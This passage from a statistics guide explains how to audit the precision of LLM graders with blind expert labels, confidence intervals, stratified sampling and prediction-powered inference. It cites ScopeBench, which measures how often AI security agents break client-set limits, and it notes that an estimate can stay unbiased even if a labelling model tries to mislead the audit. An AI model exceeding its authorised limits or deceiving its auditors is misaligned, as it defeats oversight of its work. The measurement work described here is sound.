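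In step 6, the experts should settle only their disagreements with each other. For *MIRROR*, a benchmark of how well models know their own limits, Wang (2026) labelled 420 items without seeing the automated scores, then reviewed the 42 that differed from the automated labels. Such a review is useful for finding out why a grader fails, and 40 of the 42 differences came from failures to extract the model's answer correctly. But it is a poor way to revise labels for a precision estimate, because nobody rechecks the items on which the expert wrongly agreed with the grader.

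The experts may not be able to decide every item. Suppose they confirm 152 of the 200, reject 38 and can't decide on 10. Leaving out the 10 gives a precision of 80%, but precision in the sample could be anywhere from 76% to 81%, depending on how many of the 10 are true positives. The team should report that range.

### What the experts should see

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations by theme, some unaided and others with labels suggested by a model. The same GPT-4 output had an F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. An audit that shows experts the grader's verdicts could bring back much of the inflation the team is trying to remove.

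Experts can be swayed too, though perhaps less easily than crowdworkers labelling subjective themes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

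Seeing the model's reasoning can reduce raters' accuracy as much as seeing its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on 280 chatbot-written sentences on which a fact-checking model had low confidence. Paid raters checked whether each sentence was accurate. Without help, they were right on 61.5% of the sentences that the model had misjudged. Raters who saw the model's verdict and reasoning did significantly worse on those sentences. Raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were right on 64.0% of them, and on the sentences that the model had judged correctly, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%.

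Experts should therefore get the source material, such as the contract in a refund dispute, without any model's argument about it. A debate transcript is unlikely to help either. Raters who saw two opposing arguments were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters, and the difference could be due to chance.

The labelling form can also affect the experts' answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If the form asks for a written reason when an expert rejects an item, it should also ask for one when the expert confirms it.

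Hiding the verdict doesn't work if the experts know that every item is a positive. The team can solve this by mixing in some of the grader's negatives and leaving those negatives out of the precision calculation.

### Why positives are enough for precision

Precision doesn't depend on the items the grader rejected. In the invented example, precision would be 80% whether the 8,000 negatives contained 400 truly positive items or 4,000. Recall does depend on the rejected items, so an audit of positives can't measure it.

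When a sample is drawn from all items, many of the labels go to negatives. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether reported software flaws matched known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 random findings without seeing the judge's decisions, and the judge agreed with them on 48. In both disagreements, the judge had wrongly rejected a match, so the sample contained no wrong acceptances. The researchers then checked every finding that the judge had accepted and found one error. Checking every positive eliminates sampling error and is the best choice when the list is short.

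A separate sample of negatives would let the team estimate recall. If experts labelled 200 of the 8,000 negatives, they would find about 10 that are actually positive. That scales up to 400 missed items, so recall would be 1,600 / (1,600 + 400), or 80%. But with only 10 missed items in the sample, the total number missed could plausibly be from about 220 to 720. Recall would be between 69% and 88%, even if the 1,600 were exact. The same labels would also provide a base rate and the two error rates needed to correct a benchmark score.

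### How many labels to buy

Suppose the experts confirm 160 of the 200 audited positives. The estimate of precision is 80%. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share confirmed, n is the number of items audited and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 200, it runs from 74% to 85%. If the team repeated the audit many times with new random samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true precision.

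The simpler Wald interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when errors are rare, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) avoids it. If experts confirmed all 100 items in a sample, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if the audit had proved the grader perfect. The Wilson interval would run from 96% to 100%.

To plan an audit, the team can solve the Wald formula for the sample size. For a margin of d on either side, the team needs about z² × p(1 − p) / d² labels. The table uses a precision, p, of 80%.

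| Margin | Labels needed | Labels needed if only the 2,000 positives matter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 60 |
| 5 points | 246 | 220 |
| 3 points | 683 | 510 |
| 1 point | 6,147 | 1,510 |

The last column is lower because a sample that covers much of a finite list leaves less of it unknown. That column applies if the team only wants the precision of these 2,000 positives. The middle column applies if the estimate also has to describe similar items the grader will grade later. A team with no idea of the precision can plan for the worst case, 50%, which takes 385 labels for a margin of 5 points.

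Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. If each label costs $50, the price of six minutes of an oncologist's time, narrowing the margin from 5 percentage points to 3 would add about $22,000, or twice that with two experts per item.

### Rejecting 94% and certifying 99%

Even 50 labels would usually be enough to show that the 94% in the example is too high. If the true precision were 80%, the experts would reject about 10 of the 50, giving an interval of 67% to 89%. If it were 94%, they would reject about 3, and the chance of 10 or more rejections would be below one in a thousand. With a true precision of 80%, about one audit in ten would draw an unusually good sample and produce an interval that still includes 94%.

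Certifying a very high precision is much harder, because an acceptable grader and an unacceptable one differ by only a few errors in a sample. If experts confirm all 100 items in a sample, an error rate of up to 3% remains plausible, since a grader that is wrong on 3% of its positives would produce an error-free sample about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, an error-free sample of n items rules out error rates above roughly 3/n at 95% confidence.

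By that standard, a claim of 99% precision needs 299 labels without an error. Most good graders would fail this test. A grader with a true precision of 99.5% would have no errors in 299 labels only 22% of the time.

*EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark built from first-person video, audited 756 samples against several criteria. All 756 met a limit on duration, which gives a Wilson lower bound of 99.5%. On another criterion, 746 passed (98.7%, with an interval from 97.6% to 99.3%), so 756 labels were too few to determine whether the true rate was above 99%.

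### Two audits from 2026

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents doing security work respect the limits a client sets. An automatic check proved a violation in 227 of 1,440 runs. An LLM judge read the other 1,213 and flagged 331. To audit the judge, the researchers drew 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. One expert labelled all 100 without seeing the judge's verdict, the automatic check's result or the name of the model that produced the run.

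The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flagged runs, a precision of 72% with a Wilson interval from 58% to 83%. None of the 50 sampled unflagged runs contained a violation, so measured recall was 100%. But a sample of 50 could plausibly contain no violations even if about 6% of all unflagged runs, or about 50 of the 882, did. Recall could therefore be as low as 82%.

The judge's precision was 89% on an earlier set of 100 runs, which had been available while the researchers developed it. Precision was lower on the new set because the base rate of violations fell from 74% to about 20%. The judge itself had not become worse, since it correctly cleared about 90% of the clean runs in the new set, compared with 65% in the earlier one.

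Caldwell and colleagues used the audit to correct their final scores. The judge had flagged half of the audited runs but only 27% of the runs it read, so they first reweighted the audit results to match the 27% share. This gave a false alarm rate of 9.5% on clean runs. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge had flagged 22.7% of the runs it read. The correction lowered this to (22.7 − 9.5) / 90.5, or 14.6%, and raised the model's overall score for staying within limits from 70.0% to 77.4%.

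The correction is less convincing for individual models with few flags. The judge flagged 16 of the 172 runs it read from Trinity, an open model. A 9.5% false alarm rate would produce about that many flags even if Trinity had never broken a rule, so the correction treated all 16 as false alarms. The audit covered only 50 flagged runs across eight models, too few to show whether that is right. Caldwell and colleagues sensibly present the corrected scores as a sensitivity analysis beside the uncorrected ones.

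In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited a judge at Meta that decides whether a post matches what a user of the social network Threads has asked to see. The judge rates each post as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant, and a strict filter accepts only the relevant ones. The researchers froze a list of 48,876 ratings from one week in July 2026 and drew 90 relevant, 120 partly relevant and 90 irrelevant cases from it.

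Six people produced 900 ratings of these 300 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. They were unanimous on 118. A seventh person settled 178 of the other 182, and the researchers excluded the remaining 4 for lack of evidence. The final labels confirmed 84 of the 89 accepted posts still in the sample, a precision of 94.4% with an interval from 88.8% to 98.9%.

Accepted posts made up a much smaller share of the sample than of the real mix, in which the judge rated two-thirds of cases relevant. This doesn't affect precision, because every accepted post had the same chance of selection and the equal weights cancel. Recall needs weighting because it also depends on the rejected posts. In the raw sample, the filter accepted 84 of the 176 truly relevant posts, or 48%. Weighting the accepted and rejected groups to match their real sizes raises this to about 76%.

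The ratings are the weak point of this audit. Two raters gave the same label only 68% of the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.25. When Wang and colleagues fitted a model that allows for rater error, they estimated precision at 88%, with an interval from 79% to 95%. The interval around the 94.4% estimate covers only sampling error, so a reader who saw it without the agreement figures would trust it too much. The researchers also disclose that they chose precision as the main measure after looking at the labels. A team can avoid doubts about that choice by writing down the measure, and the rule for settling disagreements, before the experts start.

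### What to publish

Chang and Zhu argue that a team should report a judge's precision only if it has saved the output of a fixed version of the judge, kept the audited items out of prompt tuning, and obtained a ruling on every item it scores. They also want every ratio reported with its counts. The scoring code they examined returned 1.0 when there was nothing to score, so a reader who saw only the ratio could have mistaken it for a flawless result.

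*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, shows how much detail it is practical to report about an audit. It gives the date of its audit (14 August 2026), the random seed used to assemble the 70 items, the length of the clinician's session (58 minutes) and what was hidden at each stage. Every result comes with a Wilson interval, because each stage had only 6 to 20 items.

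For the invented example, a complete report could fit in a short paragraph:

On 12 October 2026, we ran version 3 of the grader on all 10,000 items, and it marked 2,000 positive. We drew 200 of these at random. Two experts labelled them independently, without seeing any model's verdict, and agreed on 176. A third expert decided the other 24. The experts confirmed 160 of the 200, a precision of 80% (95% Wilson interval 74% to 85%). We did not estimate recall.

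## Choosing which positives to audit by error risk

In a random audit of 200 positives from the invented example, about 160 of the experts' labels confirm that the grader was right. A team that has some idea which positives are wrong can have the experts check more of those instead. The estimate of precision stays unbiased if the team knows every positive's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Whether the estimate's variance also falls depends on how the team divides the labels between high-risk and low-risk positives. Auditing positives in proportion to their risk of error, though an obvious choice, does no better than random sampling.

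### Where error-risk scores come from

An error-risk score estimates, before the audit, how likely each positive is to be wrong. A team that has run debates can use the debate's verdict as a crude score. In the example, experts would reject 80 of the 120 positives that the debate rejected (67%) and 320 of the 1,880 that it accepted (17%). The error rate is much higher among the rejected positives, but four in five errors are still among the positives that the debate accepted.

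The votes cast before a debate give some information about error risk. Li and colleagues found that early disagreement within a panel predicted when a correct majority would collapse, so an item that began with a two-to-one split is probably riskier than one that began with a unanimous vote. Disagreement between separate graders, or between repeated runs of the same grader, can also indicate risk.

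The evidence on whether a model's stated confidence predicts its errors is mixed. Choi and colleagues asked ten models how likely each of their answers on a multiple-choice benchmark was to be right. Answers given with higher confidence were generally right more often, but the percentages were unreliable. On a second benchmark, which used images, all eight models tested were overconfident on average, one of them by almost 60 points. Inaccurate percentages are less of a problem here, because a team only needs the score to separate riskier items from safer ones. However, Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, compared an LLM judge with exactly known truth and found that its stated confidence did not predict its actual error. Both results may be right, because a model's confidence in its own answer is different from its confidence in a grade.

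Lail also points out that a judge can be unsure either because it lacks knowledge or because experts themselves disagree on the item. If a score mixes the two, the experts will get many items that they can't settle either.

Once a team has some expert labels, it can train a model to predict the rest. *AURA* (2026) does this for judges that choose between two responses. It uses the question, the responses and the judge's choice to estimate the probability that a person would agree with the judge, and it updates the estimate as human labels arrive.

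The most valuable signals of error risk may be ones that don't depend on any model's output. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) found that LLMs mistake second-person address for toxicity. Claude Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic news comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. All seven LLMs tested had the same bias, so they would probably agree on many of these false positives, and a score based on their disagreement would miss errors that a count of second-person words would catch.

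A good risk score can concentrate errors in the top-ranked items. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked machine translations from Pali by risk and had a panel of LLMs check 3,000 of them. The panel found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 riskiest translations, 4.6% of the next 500 and about 2% of the other 2,000. But if minor errors count too, those 2,000 still had an error rate of about 11%, which is too high for an audit to skip any low-risk group.

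In the invented example, suppose the team combines several such signals and sorts the grader's 2,000 positives into three strata:

| Stratum | Positives | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,400 | 70 | 5% |
| Medium risk | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| High risk | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |

The team knows how many positives are in each stratum but not how many of them are errors. The strata must rely on some signal besides the debate's verdict. The debate rejected only 80 of the grader's false positives, so at least 90 of the 170 errors in the high-risk stratum are shared false positives, which the debate also accepted.

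### Weighting each item by its chance of selection

If risky items are more likely to enter the audit, the raw share that experts confirm is too low. The standard correction is an estimator that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952:

estimated precision = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the audited items, N is the number of positives, πᵢ is item i's chance of selection, and yᵢ is 1 if the experts confirm the item and 0 if they reject it. Dividing by πᵢ means that an audited item with a one-in-forty chance of selection counts as forty items. The estimator is unbiased because an item enters the sum with probability πᵢ and contributes yᵢ / πᵢ when it does, so its average contribution over possible samples is yᵢ.

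Suppose the team audits 35 low-risk, 80 medium-risk and 85 high-risk positives, and the experts find errors at about the true rates:

| Stratum | Audited | Confirmed | Each audited item stands for | Estimated true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 35 | 33 | 40 | 1,320 |
| Medium risk | 80 | 48 | 5 | 240 |
| High risk | 85 | 13 | 2.35 | 31 |
| Total | 200 | 94 | | 1,591 |

The estimated precision is 1,591 out of 2,000, or about 80%. Without the weights, the team would report 94 out of 200, or 47%.

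The error can be far larger when positives are rare. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) is a reduced test set for detecting money laundering that keeps every illicit transaction and twice as many benign ones. A detector that flagged everything would have 33.3% precision on this set but 0.123% on the full data. The benchmark therefore gives each benign transaction a known, non-zero chance of inclusion and uses inverse-probability weights to estimate performance on the full data.

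The score affects only which items the experts see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on a content-moderation system, describes its risk score as "sampling only, never a label". Under this rule, a poor score doesn't bias the estimate, though it may make the estimate much noisier.

### How to divide 200 audits

The standard error of a stratified estimate is

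√( Σ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ )

where Wₕ is stratum h's share of the positives, pₕ is its error rate and nₕ is the number of items audited in it. This formula leaves out the finite-population correction, which accounts for the fact that 200 audits cover a tenth of the list. Including it would lower each standard error in the next table by less than 0.2 points.

| Design | Low, medium and high risk | Errors found | Standard error |
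|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 140, 40, 20 | 40 | 2.8 points |
| In proportion to error risk | 35, 80, 85 | 106 | 2.8 points |
| Equal numbers | 67, 67, 66 | 86 | 2.3 points |
| In proportion to stratum size | exactly 140, 40, 20 | 40 | 2.2 points |
| Neyman allocation | 107, 68, 25 | 54 | 2.0 points |

In the second design, each stratum's share of the audits matches its share of the errors. Experts find more than two and a half times as many errors as they would in a random sample, but the estimate of precision is no better.

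This is not a coincidence of the numbers. Let P be the overall error rate and n the total number of audits. Auditing in proportion to risk means that nₕ = n × Wₕpₕ / P. Substituting this into the variance (the square of the standard error) gives

Σ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) × P / (n × Wₕpₕ) = (P/n) × Σ Wₕ(1 − pₕ) = P(1 − P) / n

The last step follows because Σ Wₕ(1 − pₕ) is the share of all positives that are correct, which is 1 − P. The resulting variance equals that of a simple random sample. This holds for any number of strata, provided none has an error rate of zero.

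The low-risk stratum accounts for 83% of the estimate's variance. It contains 70% of the positives but gets only 35 audits, so each error the experts find there moves the estimate by 2 points. The high-risk stratum gets 85 audits, although it contains only a tenth of the positives and nearly everything in it is wrong.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a similar problem in an audit of job postings that an LLM had labelled as remote or not. One reading in the largest stratum could represent 300 postings, and that stratum accounted for most of the uncertainty in the whole audit.

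The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best division in 1934. Each stratum should get audits in proportion to

Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

where Nₕ is the number of positives in it. The square root is largest at an error rate of 50%, where the next label is hardest to predict, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, explain the idea with an extreme case. If a stratum is entirely right or entirely wrong, a single label is enough to describe it.

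In the example, a simple random sample would need about 390 labels to give an estimate as accurate as Neyman allocation gives with 200. At $50 a label, Neyman allocation saves about $9,500.

Auditing in proportion to risk is still useful if the team wants to study the grader's mistakes as well as estimate its precision. It yields 106 errors instead of 40, and the estimate's standard error is no larger than with a random sample. Auditing equal numbers is a good compromise, with 86 errors and a standard error of 2.3 points.

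### What to expect on real data

The gains on real data are often smaller. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The model answered 80.5% of them correctly, close to the grader's precision in the invented example. The researchers grouped the answers into five bands by stated confidence, merged any band with fewer than 25 answers, and simulated each audit design 5,000 times.

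With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points with equal numbers per stratum, 2.46 points with numbers proportional to stratum size, and 2.41 points with Neyman allocation using the true error rates. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Dividing the answers by confidence therefore helped modestly, at best as much as adding about 60 labels to a simple random sample, and Neyman allocation was barely better than proportional allocation.

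Sampling equally from each stratum did badly because the strata differed greatly in size. GPT-5.5 gave high confidence to most of its answers, so an equal split put most of the labels in a few small strata. The same split worked well in the invented example only because its smallest stratum still held a tenth of the positives.

Older research reports larger reductions in the number of labels needed, partly because it addressed harder problems. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) studied tasks such as matching records between databases, where only one pair in a million may be a true match. The number of random labels needed to measure recall grows in inverse proportion to the base rate, so random sampling is impractical for these tasks. Estimating precision rarely poses this problem, because the grader's positives already form a short list in which both right and wrong items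 are usually easy to find.

Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, estimated F1 scores for image classifiers that look for rare categories, and needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. They built on an earlier result by Sawade and colleagues, who derived the best sampling probabilities for items drawn one at a time. For precision, the rule gives each positive a probability in proportion to

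√( c(1 − G)² + (1 − c)G² )

where c is the item's chance of being right and G is the grader's precision. Items that the grader rejected get a probability of zero.

In the example, this rule would select an average of about 101 low-risk, 58 medium-risk and 41 high-risk items. But the exact numbers would vary by chance, and the standard error would be about 2.6 points, compared with 2.0 under Neyman allocation. A team that can sort its positives into strata should therefore set the number of audits in each stratum in advance.

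### When the score misses shared errors

All the figures so far depend on the team knowing the error rate in each stratum. Suppose the team estimates from its score that the error rate in the low-risk stratum is 1%, when the true rate is 5%. An audit that sampled in proportion to estimated risk would take only 8 items from this stratum, 93 from the medium-risk one and 99 from the high-risk one. The estimate of precision would still be unbiased, but its standard error would rise to about 5.5 points, nearly double that of a random sample.

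The team may not notice the problem. Two times in three, the experts will find no errors among the 8 low-risk items, and the estimate will be about 83.5%. The usual formula will then treat the low-risk stratum as if it had no uncertainty, even though finding no errors in 8 items is compatible with an error rate as high as 31%. The formula will give a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% interval from 81.4% to 85.6%, which misses the true precision of 80%.

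A score built on debates is especially likely to fail in this way. Elasky and colleagues found that critics sometimes endorse a wrong answer. Any score based on disagreement between the debaters would rank those errors among the safest items, and they are also the errors that inflate pseudo-precision.

Leaving out the items that seem safe is even worse. Suppose the team sent the experts only the 120 positives that the debate rejected. The experts would confirm 40. If the team then assumed that the other 1,880 were correct, it would report a precision of 1,920 out of 2,000, or 96%, which is further from the truth than the 94% it started with. Weighting can't fix this, because the omitted items had no chance of being selected.

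The simplest protection is to spread part of the audit over all the positives, regardless of score. The following table compares designs in which the team knows the true error rates with designs in which it assumes a 1% error rate in the low-risk stratum. The mixed designs allocate 30% of the audits in proportion to stratum size.

| Design | Audits, true rates | Standard error | Audits, low stratum put at 1% | Standard error |
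|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to risk | 35, 80, 85 | 2.8 | 8, 93, 99 | 5.5 |
| 70% by risk, 30% at random | 66, 68, 66 | 2.3 | 48, 77, 75 | 2.5 |
| Neyman | 107, 68, 25 | 2.0 | 69, 96, 35 | 2.2 |
| 70% Neyman, 30% at random | 117, 60, 23 | 2.0 | 90, 79, 31 | 2.1 |

Mixing in random items makes the risk-based design workable when the risk score is wrong, and it helps even when the score is right. Neyman allocation needs less protection because its square root reduces the effect of a wrong assumed error rate. Cutting that rate from 5% to 1% divides a stratum's sampling weight by five in the risk-based design, but only by about two under Neyman allocation. Including random items has almost no downside, so there is little reason to leave them out.

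Before the experts begin, a team can check for extreme weights by computing Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the audit with only 8 low-risk items, the 200 labels have an effective size of 16. Choosing 30% of the audit at random raises it to 92. The measure is crude because it ignores differences in error rates between strata, but a value as low as 16 is a clear warning that the weights are too uneven.

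The estimate does not depend on the models being honest or accurate. Yue proves that an estimate of this kind is unbiased when the selection probabilities are known, even if the labelling model knows the human labels and tries to mislead the audit. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method in simulations where every judge failed together on about 8% of the items. Its intervals remained valid because items were randomly selected for human review. Better judges only reduced the number of human labels it needed.

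### Learning the error rates during the audit

Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure. A common solution is to begin with a small pilot. Choi and colleagues describe one version:

1. The experts label 10 random items from each stratum.
2. The team estimates each stratum's error rate as (errors + ½) / (10 + 1).
3. It divides the remaining labels by Neyman's rule, using these estimates and the number of unaudited items in each stratum.
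4. For each stratum, it adds the number of right items in the pilot to an estimate for the rest, which is the number of items outside the pilot times the share that the experts confirmed in the second round.

The extra half in the second step keeps the estimated error rate above zero when a small sample contains no errors. In the example, 10 low-risk items would contain no errors 60% of the time. If the team then estimated the rate as zero, it would assign no more labels to the low-risk group, which is 70% of its positives. The added half makes the estimate 4.5%, close to the true 5%.

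The fourth step keeps the two rounds separate because the pilot results influence how many items the team draws later. Pooling all the labels from a stratum could bias the estimate.

Kumar and Raj point out that a small pilot can give poor estimates and so send the remaining labels to the wrong strata, while a large one uses up the budget labeling equal numbers from each stratum before the better allocation can be used.

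The alternative is to update after every label. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed a method called ATLAS to check species labels on wildlife photographs, which can determine how much landowners earn from biodiversity credits. To estimate the share of wrong labels, it works as follows:

1. ATLAS predicts the error rate in each stratum from the labels so far, starting at 50% everywhere.
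2. It picks a stratum at random. Stratum size determines 30% of the selection probability, and Neyman's rule, applied to the predictions, determines the other 70%.
3. An expert checks one random item from that stratum.
4. ATLAS corrects its predicted overall error rate by adding (finding − prediction) / (N × the item's chance of selection), where the finding is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.
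5. It combines these corrected values into an interval and stops when the interval is narrow enough.

Ordinary confidence intervals require a sample size fixed in advance. If a team checks a 95% interval after each label and stops as soon as it likes the result, the interval will exclude the true value more than 5% of the time. ATLAS instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed so that all of them contain the true value with the stated probability. The team can therefore stop at any point.

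Lin and colleagues ran ATLAS 100 times on each of four datasets that already had corrected labels. They counted how many audits it took to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence, and compared that with the number the same method needed under random sampling.

| Dataset | Labels | Strata | Median audits, ATLAS | Median audits, random | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
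| Kenyan wildlife photographs | 33,403 | 46 | 603 | 814 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10N (everyday images) | 50,000 | 40 | 790 | 980 | 19% |
| ReImageNet (images) | 30,908 | 964 | 1,394 | 1,539 | 9% |
| CleanCoNLL (names in news text) | 301,353 | 9 | 281 | 293 | 4% |

The savings are useful but well below the one-half saving in the invented example. They were smallest on CleanCoNLL, where only 1.2% of labels were wrong, so random sampling was already efficient. ReImageNet's 964 strata averaged 32 images each, which probably left too few audits per stratum to learn much about each stratum's error rate. On CIFAR-10N, the strata were based on the submitted label and whether two other annotators agreed with it. A team might similarly build strata from its grader's verdicts and those of other models.

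Lin and colleagues also tested an earlier method that samples in proportion to predicted error. On the Kenyan data, it typically failed to reach the target within 5,000 audits. This fits the equality above but doesn't test it cleanly, because the earlier method also calculates its intervals differently. On ReImageNet, it needed 1,671 audits, not many more than ATLAS.

The most useful results for a team with debate-based scores come from deliberate sabotage of the predictions on the Kenyan data:

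| Predictions | Audits compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 26% fewer |
| Moderately overconfident | 8% fewer |
| Strongly overconfident | 43% more |
| Ranking reversed for the first 25 audits | 1% more |
| Ranking reversed for the first 100 audits | 17% more |
| Ranking reversed throughout | 150% more |

Underconfidence did almost no harm. Strong overconfidence made ATLAS slower than random sampling, even though the strata were still ranked correctly by uncertainty and 30% of the selection probability did not depend on the predictions. When the ranking was reversed throughout, 35 of the 100 runs did not reach the target within 5,000 audits. The guarantee on the intervals still held in every case.

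Starting assumptions mattered in the same way. ATLAS needed between 603 and 631 audits when its starting estimate of the share of correct labels was anywhere from 20% to 80%, but 2,352 when that estimate was 100%. A team that trusts a pseudo-precision of 94% as its starting estimate is making a milder version of that mistake. It is safer to start with a mid-range estimate and correct it with the experts' labels.

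The 30% random share worked well on the Kenyan photographs and the two image datasets, where it was either the best value tested or within 22 audits of the best. About 70% worked best on CleanCoNLL, probably because errors were so rare that early estimates were misleading.

### Hard cases and representative ones

Teams often audit difficult cases without recording selection probabilities. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) show how much the choice of sample can matter in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*. Their pipeline generates questions about a customer database and SQL queries to answer them. Several models write a query for each question, the system runs a debate on cases where they disagree, and a GPT-4o-mini judge checks whether each surviving query is faithful to its question.

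Two of the authors labelled 234 cases, most of which the judge had flagged as unfaithful. The judge's kappa was 0.04 on this set, hardly better than chance, and 0.42 on 200 cases drawn at random. Liu and colleagues report both figures and warn that either one alone would be misleading. The 0.04 comes from cases chosen because the judge was likely to be wrong about them, but the 0.42 doesn't show how badly it did on those cases.

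In the enriched set, the judge flagged 148 of the 192 faithful queries and 36 of the 42 unfaithful ones, so the precision of its flags was about 20%. This figure would apply to all of the judge's flags only if the flagged cases in the set were a random sample of those flags.

The enriched set was much better for finding out what had gone wrong. In about two-thirds of the false flags, the judge saw a legitimate code such as "E" or "z" in a column of grades, assumed that only A to D were valid, and rejected the query for including it. A random sample of 200 would have contained far fewer examples of this mistake. Hiding the preview of the query's results raised kappa on the enriched set from 0.04 to 0.37, and replacing the judge with a stronger model raised it to 0.72.

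When Crayton checked the scorer for unsupported claims, the gap in precision between difficult and representative cases varied with the prompt. After a neutral prompt that asked the chatbot to reconsider its answer, precision was 66.7% in the difficult sample and 95.8% (23 of 24) in the representative one. After a prompt in which the user claimed authority, the figures were 63.3% and 96.6%. With no prompting, they were 68.4% and 79.4%.

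Of the three conditions, spontaneous answers had the highest precision among the hard cases and the lowest in the representative sample, though the samples are too small to be sure of either ranking. Crayton concludes that an audit of hard cases can reveal failures but can't estimate precision without a justified sampling model and weights.

If a team records the selection probabilities from the start, it can use the same 200 labels to study many errors and, after weighting them, to get an unbiased estimate for all the positives.

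### The closest study to the whole chain

No published study seems to tune a grader on debate labels and then choose which of its positives to audit by their risk of error. The closest is probably *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents that carry out business tasks. Its labelling pipeline uses two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and a debate stage to decide whether each of an agent's turns is grounded in the evidence.

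The researchers then drew 60 turns that the pipeline had labelled grounded and 60 it had labelled ungrounded, leaving out turns that were still disputed after the debate. Two reviewers labelled all 120 independently and settled their six disagreements without seeing the machine labels.

The reviewers confirmed all 60 grounded labels. Of the 60 ungrounded labels, one reviewer confirmed 32 and the other 30. The pipeline matched the reviewers' final verdicts on 94 of the 120 turns, a raw agreement of 78%, so 34 of the ungrounded labels were right. If "ungrounded" is the positive verdict, precision was 57%, with a Wilson interval from 44% to 68%.

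The judges on their own agreed with the reviewers on 92 and 96 turns, so the sample provides no evidence that the debate made the labels more accurate. The reviewers checked equal numbers of each label instead of sampling by risk, and there was no separate grader tuned to match the debate. Half of the sampled turns were labelled "grounded", and the reviewers found no errors in those labels. A team interested only in the precision of the "ungrounded" label could have used all 120 reviews on turns with that label and narrowed the interval from 24 points to about 17.

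## Combining the audit with the debate labels

An audit of 200 positives leaves 1,800 that no expert has seen, but all of them already have debate labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses those labels without assuming they are correct. It can narrow the interval around audited precision, or give an interval of the same width with fewer expert labels. In the invented example it saves very few expert labels, because the debate upholds nearly all of the tuned grader's positives.

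### Subtracting the excess

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in 2023. Applied to precision, it starts from pseudo-precision over all the positives and subtracts the average excess of debate labels over expert labels in the audit:

estimated precision = pseudo-precision − (share of audited items that the debate accepted − share that the experts confirmed)

The debate accepted 94% of the full list. Suppose that it accepted 184 of the 200 audited positives (92%) and the experts confirmed 157 (78.5%). The debate's rate on the sample is 13.5 points above the experts', so the PPI estimate is 94 − 13.5 = 80.5%. The audit alone would have given 78.5%. The debate's lower acceptance rate on the sample suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the full list, and PPI adjusts for this difference.

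The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the debate labels are. Averaged over random samples, the excess in the audit equals the excess on the full list, which is 94 − 80 = 14 points, so the estimate averages 94 − 14 = 80%, the true precision. If the team replaced the debate's verdicts with coin flips, pseudo-precision would be about 50%, the experts would confirm 30 points more than the coin accepted, and the estimate would still average 80%. If the debate accepted every item, PPI would give the same answer as the plain audit.

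The argument requires a random sample. If the experts get mostly items whose debate labels are correct, the measured excess will be too small and the estimate too high. A team that audits risky items more often has to weight each item's excess by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Bad debate labels don't bias the estimate, but they can make it noisier. In the example, the debate labels differ from the expert labels on 18% of the positives and put precision 14 points higher. The variance per audited item is therefore 0.18 − 0.14² = 0.1604. With expert labels alone it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so PPI gains nothing. If the debate labels were coin flips, the variance would be 0.41, and the standard error of a 200-item audit would rise from 2.8 to 4.5 points.

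### PPI++: choosing how much weight to give the debate

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that controls how far the debate labels can move the estimate:

estimated precision = share that the experts confirmed + λ × (pseudo-precision − share of audited items that the debate accepted)

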